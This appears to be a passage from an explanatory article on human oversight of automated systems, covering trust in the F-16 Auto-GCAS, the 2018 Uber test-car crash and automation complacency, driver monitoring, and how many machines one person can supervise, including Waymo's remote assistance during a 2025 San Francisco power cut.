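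Trust kept rising even though a new kind of nuisance takeover appeared in the second year. These takeovers probably did so little damage to trust because pilots could predict when they would occur and do something about them. By the third year, engineers were preparing a fix.

The study can't separate the effect of the saves from those of training, better information and technical fixes, because they all came at about the same time. Fewer pilots took part each year, and those who disliked the system may have been less willing to answer. Lyons also works for a laboratory that helped develop it. Still, these weaknesses alone probably don't explain a change from moderate to nearly universal trust, especially since the researchers passed complaints to the engineers.

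High trust is appropriate here only if the system deserves it. AFRL's own page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since 2014. Lockheed Martin's page counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither page dates its count, so the true number may be higher. Counting saves also takes some judgement, because a distracted pilot, unlike an unconscious one, might have looked up in time.

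Other forces are now buying the technology. It reached the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit its F-16s with a system that takes control to prevent a crash, according to *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* in the Israeli newspaper Maariv.

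### Quick to lose, slow to gain

People often say that trust is quick to lose and slow to gain. Many mathematical models of trust in machines cannot represent this, because they assume that a good result raises trust as much as an equally bad one lowers it. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) presents a model without that assumption, fitted to data from 51 non-pilots.

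Each participant supervised a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres wide. Participants could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably. They reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of five percentage points, and did subtraction problems in their spare time to divide their attention. The researchers fitted the model to one session and tested it on a second.

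In simplified form, the model calculates trust from one moment to the next like this:

new trust = *a* × old trust + *b* × performance + *c*

Performance is how fast the robots have been finding survivors lately, compared with a benchmark based on their average so far. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* have one set of values when performance is below the benchmark and another when it is at or above it. If the two sets are equal, trust responds the same way to good and bad performance.

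The researchers sorted the participants into three groups by how much of their old trust carried over in good and bad periods. About 59% were "ambivalent", with similar values of *a* in both. Even in this group, *b* was nearly three times as large when performance was poor, so a shortfall moved trust much more than an equal surplus did. About 33% were "pessimistic", meaning they lost trust quickly and gained it slowly, and 8% were "optimistic", with the opposite pattern. The exact percentages correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, not 51. With only four people, the optimistic group is too small to support much of a conclusion.

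The pessimistic group's fitted values of *b* are also odd because they are negative, which would mean that better performance slightly lowers trust. People are unlikely to react this way, so the participants were probably responding to something that the performance measure missed. The model is more convincing as evidence that people differ and that a single formula for everyone predicts badly. In the second session, each of the three group models had a smaller worst error than the model for the whole population.

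If failures lower a person's trust more than successes raise it, a machine must succeed more often than it fails to keep that trust. Suppose trust falls by 10 points after each failure and rises by 2 after each success. It then takes five successes to make up for one failure, so trust will drift down unless the machine succeeds at least five times in six, or about 83% of the time. Someone whose trust rises and falls by 5 points needs a success rate of only 50%.

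This is a serious problem for a safety system, because most pilots will never need it to save them. If it took control needlessly even once a year, nearly every takeover a typical pilot experienced would be a failure, however many lives the system saved elsewhere. That is another reason to put avoiding needless takeovers ahead of avoiding collisions.

The F-16 pilots' trust also depended on what had happened to other people, and a model of trust in a squadron would need another term for this. In the third year of the field study, about two-thirds of the pilots had never experienced a takeover, yet they trusted the system. They had watched the video, heard the stories and practised the manoeuvre. The participants in the robot study had only a few minutes of their own experience and nothing to lose if a robot failed. Stories can also mislead, because a dramatic rescue makes a better video than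 an uneventful flight or a fault that a technician repaired on the ground.

### Flying lower because the system is there

Before Auto-GCAS entered service, Koltai and colleagues worried that pilots would trust it too much. Its designers intended pilots to fly exactly as they had before, but three of the 15 test pilots said it would change how people flew, and one said he had flown lower and more comfortably because of it.

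The chevrons are part of this concern because they let a pilot see a takeover coming but also show how close the jet can get to the ground before the system acts. Pilots who tested the system during development tended to want the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for use in the squadrons wanted them on. By the third year of the field study, according to Lyons, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing (diving at a ground target and firing the jet's gun). Pilots fly more safely if they use the chevrons to stop a dive earlier, but they are treating a safety system as a combat aid if they use them to continue an attack closer to the ground.

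If the system prevents 98% of crashes, pilots would have to get into otherwise fatal situations 50 times as often to cancel the benefit. However, the 98% comes from an analysis of past accidents, in which nobody was relying on the system. If pilots begin to fly closer to the ground on purpose, errors in the terrain map or the jet's estimated position will matter more, and the system may prevent a smaller share of crashes. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to compare how low pilots fly with and without the chevrons. That would be better evidence than pilots' own accounts, since pilots may not notice a gradual change in their habits.

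### How far the lesson carries to AI wingmen

Auto-GCAS has several advantages that most autonomous systems lack. It has one task and one manoeuvre, and it doesn't have to deal with moving obstacles or deception. It is designed to avoid hitting the ground, which the pilot also wants. Its successes are easy to see, because anyone watching the student's video can tell what would have happened without the system. By contrast, if an uncrewed aircraft attacks one of two possible targets, no recording will show whether the other would have been a better choice.

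The system also takes no decision away from a pilot who could have made it, because when the pilot is unconscious and 1.5 seconds are left, the only alternative to an automatic recovery is a crash. This makes it easier to accept than a machine that overrules a pilot who is awake and disagrees. A mistaken recovery usually makes the pilot miss an attack or lose a few seconds of training, while firing a weapon by mistake can kill someone.

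The design method is more widely useful than the high trust it produced. Designers of other machines can also measure when operators would act for themselves, and let users practise with the machine's response before they need it. But this works best when operators largely agree on what to do. Pilots may all pull up at about the same moment but disagree about how an uncrewed aircraft should approach an enemy, and then designers have no single threshold to find.

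The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. It is also developing software that can fly a fighter with its pilot still on board. That pilot has to decide how much attention to give the software, whereas *Auto-GCAS* pilots can forget about the system until it acts. A pilot who concentrates on the battle and leaves the flying to the software risks the out-of-the-loop problem. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) explores ways to help pilots divide their attention between monitoring the software and their other tasks without adding much to their workload.

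A pilot working with an uncrewed wingman has to decide whether to trust it many times in one mission. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) studied how the accuracy of a computer's recommendations affects trust when people direct these aircraft in complex missions. The pilot has time to accept or reject each recommendation, so they have to adjust their trust to the quality of each one. This requires much more of the pilot than leaving a system switched on for the whole flight.

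Some evidence suggests that pilots can be this discriminating. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports that an experienced fighter pilot can tell reliable drones from unreliable ones in the same group. This matters because a pilot who lost trust in the whole group after one drone failed would stop using the reliable ones too. But recognising an unreliable drone is easier than knowing in which situations a generally reliable one will fail, and pilots need the second skill when software is brittle.

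The wingmen also have a much shorter record than Auto-GCAS, which had been in development for about 30 years when it reached the squadrons. In April 2026 a prototype called the YFQ-42 crashed. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that a glitch in an autopilot newly designed for the aircraft caused the crash. Pilots who are wary of flying beside it at this stage probably have good reason to be, though one prototype crash does not show that the finished aircraft will be unreliable.

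## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, 2018

Auto-GCAS steps in when a pilot fails to act, whereas the self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 needed a person to step in when the software failed. On the night of 18 March, the car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down for five of the six seconds before the crash.

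The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own sensors and software. It drove itself around a mapped 11-mile route. Vasquez was on the loop, meaning the car kept going unless she took over. Uber told its operators to watch the road with their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake.

### The last six seconds

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg. The car then based most of its classifications of her on lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

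| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
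| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
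| 0.02 | Switches off because the operator has taken the wheel | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

### Why the software did not brake

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its recent movement. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and treated her as a new object. She was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified and tracked them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber knew that people crossed this way, because it trained its operators to look out for them.

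Once the software detected an emergency, two design decisions kept it from braking hard. It first waited one second, in case the emergency was a false alarm or the operator took over, but did not alert the operator when the wait began. After that, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

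The designers of Auto-GCAS also worried about false alarms, but they had the system act while the jet could still recover. Uber's one-second wait came when there was almost no time left. Rough calculations suggest that without the wait, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, they suggest it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

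The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not able to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research centre got a similar result on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict by changing its radars' frequency and working with Volvo to run both systems together.

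### How long an operator needs to take over

Vasquez looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that controlled the test equipment, but the tablet had recorded no input from her at that time. The phone was outside the camera's view, so the NTSB relied on the direction of her gaze and the streaming records to infer that she was looking at it.

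A driver watching the road might have missed Herzberg while the car was rounding a bend. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 243 feet away and Herzberg had just entered the next lane. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start braking. At its speed, the car needed about 70 feet to stop under full braking, so a driver who first saw her as the road straightened could have waited more than two and a half seconds before braking and still stopped in time.

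It is less certain how early a driver would have seen her. In a test at the site, a police officer spotted a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. On average, drivers took just under three seconds to respond to a request to take control, and longer if they were holding a device or looking at another task. Most of these studies used simulators, and a driver who has touched the wheel may still not understand the situation. Vasquez's times were similar or shorter. Earlier in the trip, she took more than three seconds to respond to an alarm. Before the crash, she reacted quickly enough once she looked at the road, starting to steer after about a second and braking less than a second later, but she looked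 up too late.

An alarm could have made up for this only if it had sounded about four seconds before impact, but at that point the software still classified Herzberg as a vehicle outside the car's path. Uber could have set an alarm to sound whenever an object's classification kept changing, but that alarm might have sounded so often that operators learned to ignore it.

### From two operators to one

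Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat ready to take over, while the other made notes on a laptop about anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver had to look away from the road to make notes. A second person might not have seen Herzberg either, since they would often have been looking at the laptop, but their presence would have made it harder for the driver to watch television.

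Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors seldom reviewed the video unless someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and the real number was probably higher. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving and had received an award for her performance.

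The company had no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no background in safety management. Arizona did not require Uber to submit a safety plan before testing.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber's managers had become complacent too. The car seemed to be performing well, so they decided they no longer needed a second person in it. They removed this human check at about the same time as they were relying on a human to compensate for the missing emergency braking.

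### Experiments on complacency

The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people check a machine too little because it usually works. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. In the study, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants kept the aircraft on target by hand and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions the system missed.

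For some participants, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system caught roughly a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose system varied caught about four-fifths. Some people in the constant group had a system that missed almost half of all malfunctions, so high reliability was not the only cause of complacency, and people may also stop paying attention to a system that behaves the same way for long enough.

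When participants only had to monitor the system, they caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. This suggests that Vasquez might have done much better without the phone. But malfunctions in the simulator were frequent, while a safety operator may wait through many shifts for a serious one, which makes it much harder to stay vigilant. So the experiment does not show that an operator without a phone would have stayed alert night after night.

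Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several tasks has to divide their attention, and will miss some events even if they divide it as well as possible. If a fault stays visible for five seconds and an operator can glance at the gauge only every 20 seconds, the operator will miss about three quarters of the faults without neglecting anything. To demonstrate complacency, researchers would have to show that people looked less often than they should have. This is a good criticism of the 1993 experiment, which measured missed failures. It is a weaker defense of Vasquez, because spending a third of the trip on a phone was not a sensible way to divide her attention.

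*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. Seeing the machine fail does seem to keep people alert. The forensic site Visual Expert describes a 2020 simulator study by Fu and colleagues in which an automated car detected most crossing pedestrians but missed some. Its supervisors stayed vigilant, braked hard and avoided the pedestrians it missed. A company could not let a car miss real pedestrians to keep its operators alert, but it could test them with staged failures on a closed track.

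### Drivers who supervise their own cars

Uber's operators had three weeks of training and were paid to watch the road. Millions of ordinary drivers now do a similar job in cars with partial automation, which controls steering and speed but requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over.

*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers. After a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The study took place on real roads, where the drivers' own lives were at risk, so complacency also occurs outside the laboratory.

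In March 2026 the NTSB reported on two fatal crashes from 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Mustang Mach-Es ran into stationary vehicles at highway speed. Neither the drivers nor the automation braked or tried to steer away (CNN, 2026). The NTSB found that both drivers had relied too much on the system, as quoted in the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag. The San Antonio driver was probably looking at the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, speeding and probably using a phone.

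The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about automation than it first appears, because a drunk driver might well have crashed without BlueCruise. The NTSB notes that moments earlier, another driver had reacted in time to swerve around the same stopped cars, but then lost control and hit the roadside barrier.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, is investigating comma.ai's driver-assistance software, openpilot, over five crashes that killed three people (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). All five involved stopped vehicles. The regulator is also investigating 3.2 million Teslas after crashes in which the self-driving feature failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). The Tesla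 failures look like brittleness, and a driver who has relaxed in clear weather may be poorly prepared for them.

Condon's main story shows why investigators need the car's data. A Tesla in Texas crashed into a house and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving feature was on, but the NTSB found that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

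It is hard to tell from these cases whether partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that, by Ford's count, drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise by the autumn of 2026. A crash rate can't be calculated from two investigated crashes, because there may have been others. The NTSB has asked for rules requiring cars to record crash data and report crashes automatically.

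### Cameras that track gaze, and other remedies

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it installed cameras that tracked where the operator was looking. If the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, a chime sounded and a supervisor received a report. This system would probably have caught Vasquez looking away long before the crash, since one of her glances down lasted 26.5 seconds. The report matters because an operator could get used to a chime but would find it harder to ignore a supervisor who had seen the video.

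An ordinary driver has no supervisor, and the evidence on cars' monitoring of drivers is less encouraging. The NTSB found that Ford's system missed glances away from the road. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that some drivers learned to do other things while still satisfying the car's reminders. Drivers learn to nudge the steering wheel if the car accepts that as proof of attention. The car website Motor1 says that this research covered only 29 drivers, but also that IIHS gave nearly all of 14 carmakers poor ratings for their monitoring.

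These results count more against weak monitoring than against monitoring in general. Drivers can get around a steering-wheel sensor more easily than a camera that tracks their eyes. But the camera measures only where they look, and they can stare at the road while thinking about something else.

Another approach is to leave the driver part of the task, as some systems do by allowing small steering corrections without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* found that owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The survey relied on self-reports, and more careful drivers may have chosen those cars. Still, the idea fits Bainbridge's advice to keep operators practised by giving them some manual control.

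Uber's other changes relied less on anyone's attention. The company put a second person back in the car, stopped discarding an object's earlier movements and removed the one-second wait before braking. It also cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which reduces the stopping distance by about two-thirds. In Uber's simulation of the crash with newer software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Engineers who know how a crash happened can usually write software that avoids it, so the simulation is weak evidence that the car would brake in time for the next unusual pedestrian. The lower speed and Volvo's emergency braking offer better protection against unforeseen mistakes.

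### Whether to blame the operator

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and precautions against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision. This ranks the operator first among the causes, although the agency does not assign legal blame.

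The courts dealt only with the operator. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

There is a reasonable case for holding Vasquez responsible. She knew that Uber prohibited phones, and she could have put hers away. Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who were watching their screens and saw the wrong symbol, she was not watching the road. Complacency may explain why her attention drifted, but it is a weaker excuse for starting a television show before the drive.

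Uber had good reason to expect this kind of failure, which is the case against blaming Vasquez alone. Psychologists had known for decades that people are poor at monitoring reliable machines, and Uber had already caught 18 of its own operators using their phones. It still relied mainly on an operator's attention to prevent crashes, then removed the colleague who might have helped maintain that attention. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had limited control. The term fits Vasquez in part, because she did not decide to switch off Volvo's automatic braking, make the software wait before braking or leave the videos unwatched, but she did control her phone use.

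Both Vasquez and Uber could have prevented Herzberg's death, so it seems wrong that only Vasquez faced charges. Punishing operators is also a poor way to prevent future crashes. Uber had already fired nine of the operators it caught using phones, but Vasquez still used hers.

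## One person supervising many machines, in robot swarms and driverless taxis

Uber's test car had one person watching one machine. A driverless taxi company needs each person to supervise many cars, because it saves nothing on drivers if it pays someone to watch every car. Armed forces that want large numbers of cheap drones face the same problem, since a single drone patrol could already take 170 people. Engineers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines that one person can supervise effectively.

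### A formula for fan-out

Suppose the depot buys more drones. Each one flies well for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of the guard's attention, perhaps to look at an unclear shape. The ten minutes are its neglect time, meaning how long it runs well unattended, and the 30 seconds are its interaction time. While the first drone flies alone, the guard can deal with 20 others, one after another, and then return to the first just as it needs help again. That makes 21 drones. In general:

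fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Now suppose the guard loses a minute at each switch, while the video loads and the guard works out where the drone is and what it has been doing. Each drone then takes 90 seconds instead of 30, so the guard has time for only six others in the ten minutes, and the fan-out falls to 7. A better autopilot could bring the figure back to 21, but the drones would have to fly unattended for 30 minutes instead of ten, and improving the display would probably be cheaper.

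Even 21 is an upper limit, reachable only if the guard never has a free second and the drones need help in strict rotation. If they needed it at random, and the interactions varied in length around 30 seconds, each drone would wait an average of about a minute and a half for the guard, according to standard queueing theory. With 15 drones, the wait would still be about 40 seconds. Whether this matters depends on what the drone does in the meantime. One that hovers over the fence wastes a little battery, but one that has lost its satellite signal beside the main road may come down on the road.

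The formula covers only the guard's time, and people may reach some other limit first. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment in which people supervised simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles, giving only high-level orders and never steering. Their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared every four minutes or every two. If time had been the only limit, people should have managed fewer missiles at the faster pace, so the difficulty may have been keeping track of so many at once. The experiment tested only three group sizes, however, so it could have missed a small drop in the number they could manage. Air traffic control studies found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft, but Cummings and colleagues warn that these results don't apply to every kind of work.

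### Giving orders to a whole swarm

One way around the formula is to command the group instead of each machine. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, explored this in its OFFSET programme, which used mixed swarms of cheap ground robots and drones. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes one method from the programme, in which the user draws on a touchscreen to show how the robots should spread out. Software turns the drawing into a target distribution and sends it to every robot, and the robots move to match it. The user watches their progress directly and on a map and plots, then draws again. A drawing takes no longer for 100 robots than for ten, so the interaction time doesn't grow with the swarm.

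Broken robots still need attention one at a time. Suppose each robot needs three minutes of individual care every two hours because of a flat battery or a lost signal. Ten robots need half an hour of care, which one person can easily manage. A hundred robots need five hours of care every two hours, which would take two and a half people working without breaks. The person directing the swarm by touchscreen is no busier than before, but the larger swarm needs more staff to look after individual robots.

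*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by one of the OFFSET teams, describes a similar division of labour. Over five large field experiments, the team settled into five roles. A swarm commander set the objectives and changed the plan during the mission, but did not command the robots directly. A swarm operator turned the plan into tactics, sent them to the swarm and reported what it found. The other roles were swarm health engineer, field operations officer and field support staff. One person could therefore direct the swarm, but needed others to plan the mission and look after the robots.

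It is also hard to tell when a swarm operator has too much to do. Some researchers have tried to measure workload from blood flow in the brain, but Cummings and colleagues caution that such signals are noisy and differ greatly from person to person. Swarm size may also change during a mission, a problem that *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines. An operator who can handle a constant 50 robots might not cope when another 50 join midway.

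### What remote staff do for driverless cars

Each driverless taxi drives itself, rather than taking orders as part of a swarm, and contacts a person when its software has low confidence about what to do. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven companies how this remote assistance works.

The companies give their staff different powers. Staff at the driverless truck company Aurora can only give information or advice, and a truck that gets no answer should pull over safely by itself (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla's staff can nudge a stopped car forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it remotely at up to 10 mph, according to the company's letter to Markey. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but by February it had used it only in training.

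Waymo's remote assistance agents mostly answer questions. They might check whether a car is clean and empty, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car's software decides whether to take the suggestion, and it controls the steering and brakes throughout. An exchange usually lasts seconds, and the agent then returns to a pool to wait for a request from any other car. A separate team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing.

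Unlike the safety operator in Uber's test car, agents do not watch one particular car. They do not have to stay alert for a rare failure, because the car alerts them. But they have not seen what led up to each request, and they can help only if the software detects that it needs help. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars after some entered closed freeway lanes and some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Software that misreads such a scene with high confidence may never request help.

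### Why the average number of cars per person misleads

In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week. With the November fleet, 70 agents would have 64 cars each, but Waymo has probably hired more people since.

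None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its cars request help, but Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on the help its cars get. Seventy agents provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars make more than 400,000 trips in that time. Even if the agents never paused, they could spend at most about 1.8 minutes on the average trip. The true figure must be lower, which supports Waymo's claim that the software does nearly all the driving.

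However, an average does not show whether there are enough people when requests surge. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for 30 seconds of help once an hour. That is 90,000 seconds, or 25 hours, of work every hour, which keeps 25 people busy. If each car instead asks five times an hour, the fleet needs 125 people.

| Requests per car per hour | People kept busy by 3,000 cars | Cars per person |
|---|---|---|
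| 1 | 25 | 120 |
| 2.8 | 70 | 43 |
| 5 | 125 | 24 |

In this example, a company with 70 people on duty can answer 140 requests a minute and looks overstaffed on an ordinary day. If 160 requests a minute come in, 14% more than it can handle, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and each new request waits more than two minutes for a person.

Requests are likely to surge like this because one event can affect many cars at once. Alarms in a power station surge for the same reason. Cummings and colleagues describe the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when a valve stuck open and operators faced hundreds of alarms in a short time. The operators could not take them all in, so they concentrated on a few wrong explanations and ignored information that didn't fit.

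### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, and sometimes asks an agent to confirm that crossing is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes this check as a precaution from the company's early days that had worked in smaller power cuts.

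Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had little trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests to agents rose far above their usual number. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood at dark junctions until they got an answer. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

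Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. Some of these stops were unrelated to traffic lights, because the streets were also congested. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars when it refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, since one car could stop several times. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports the figure correctly.

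The stops still did harm. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times. KQED found that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, so the cars' requests had also delayed the people trying to get the cars moved.

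Some cars were blocking one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, staff may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. The fan-out formula has the same weakness, since it gives the right answer only if helping one machine does not depend on what the others are doing.

The software could generally handle dark junctions, since Waymo's cars crossed them more than 7,000 times that day. The failure was mostly in the company's planning for a surge in confirmation requests. It is reasonable for a car to wait for confirmation when someone answers within seconds, but Waymo kept this rule as its fleet grew, and did not relax it in the hours between the first dark lights and the surge. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power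 cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo blames the backlog for the delays, but in an earthquake a lost connection might matter more, and extra staff would not restore it.

Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This is a form of what Cummings and colleagues call adaptive automation, in which the machine takes on more work when people are overloaded. They warn that adjustments planned for particular events will probably fail in unexpected ones. A blackout setting may be little use in a flood, for example.

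Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a more general safeguard in its letter to Markey. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and can add staff, pass work to another centre or take cars out of service. This could work whatever causes the surge, but only if the company acts before a backlog builds up and if the cars can get off the road without help.

Since July 2026, California has required driverless taxi companies to let emergency services reach a human operator within 30 seconds. At a hearing in March, Waymo's representative could not say how many people the company had added to handle surges.

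### Advice or driving

The companies argue that remote help is advice, and that safety does not depend on getting it quickly. Most of the time this seems right. In its letter to Markey, Waymo gives an example in which an agent suggested a path and the software held back because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Waymo also says that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before an agent replies.

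But if a car waits at a junction until someone confirms that it may cross, that person is in the loop for the decision to cross, even without touching the controls. During the power cut, some cars depended on this "advice" to move.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, sets out the critics' case, including the argument that delay could make remote advice out of date. At Waymo, a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an agent in the United States, or 250 milliseconds if the agent is abroad. A car going 30 mph travels about four feet in that extra tenth of a second. The senator's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledge that nobody has established such a limit for advice. According to Motional's letter to Markey, its cars are usually stopped or moving very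 slowly when they get help. The signal delay also looks minor beside the wait for a free agent in San Francisco, since a two-minute wait is 480 times as long as the delay from abroad.

This also weakens the complaint about where staff are located, at least as an explanation of the problems during the power cut. A member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors asked Waymo how it could justify relying on people in the Philippines during an emergency. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that their location had made no difference. That is plausible, because the length of a backlog depends on how many people are on duty and how fast they work. The power cut did not test the other objections Markey's office has to overseas staff, including weaker protection of data under foreign law.

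The complaint about qualifications has more merit. Waymo's agents in the Philippines need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places they serve and makes all agents requalify every six months. An American licence would add little, since road rules also differ between states. The rate at which agents give wrong answers matters more, but Waymo does not publish it.

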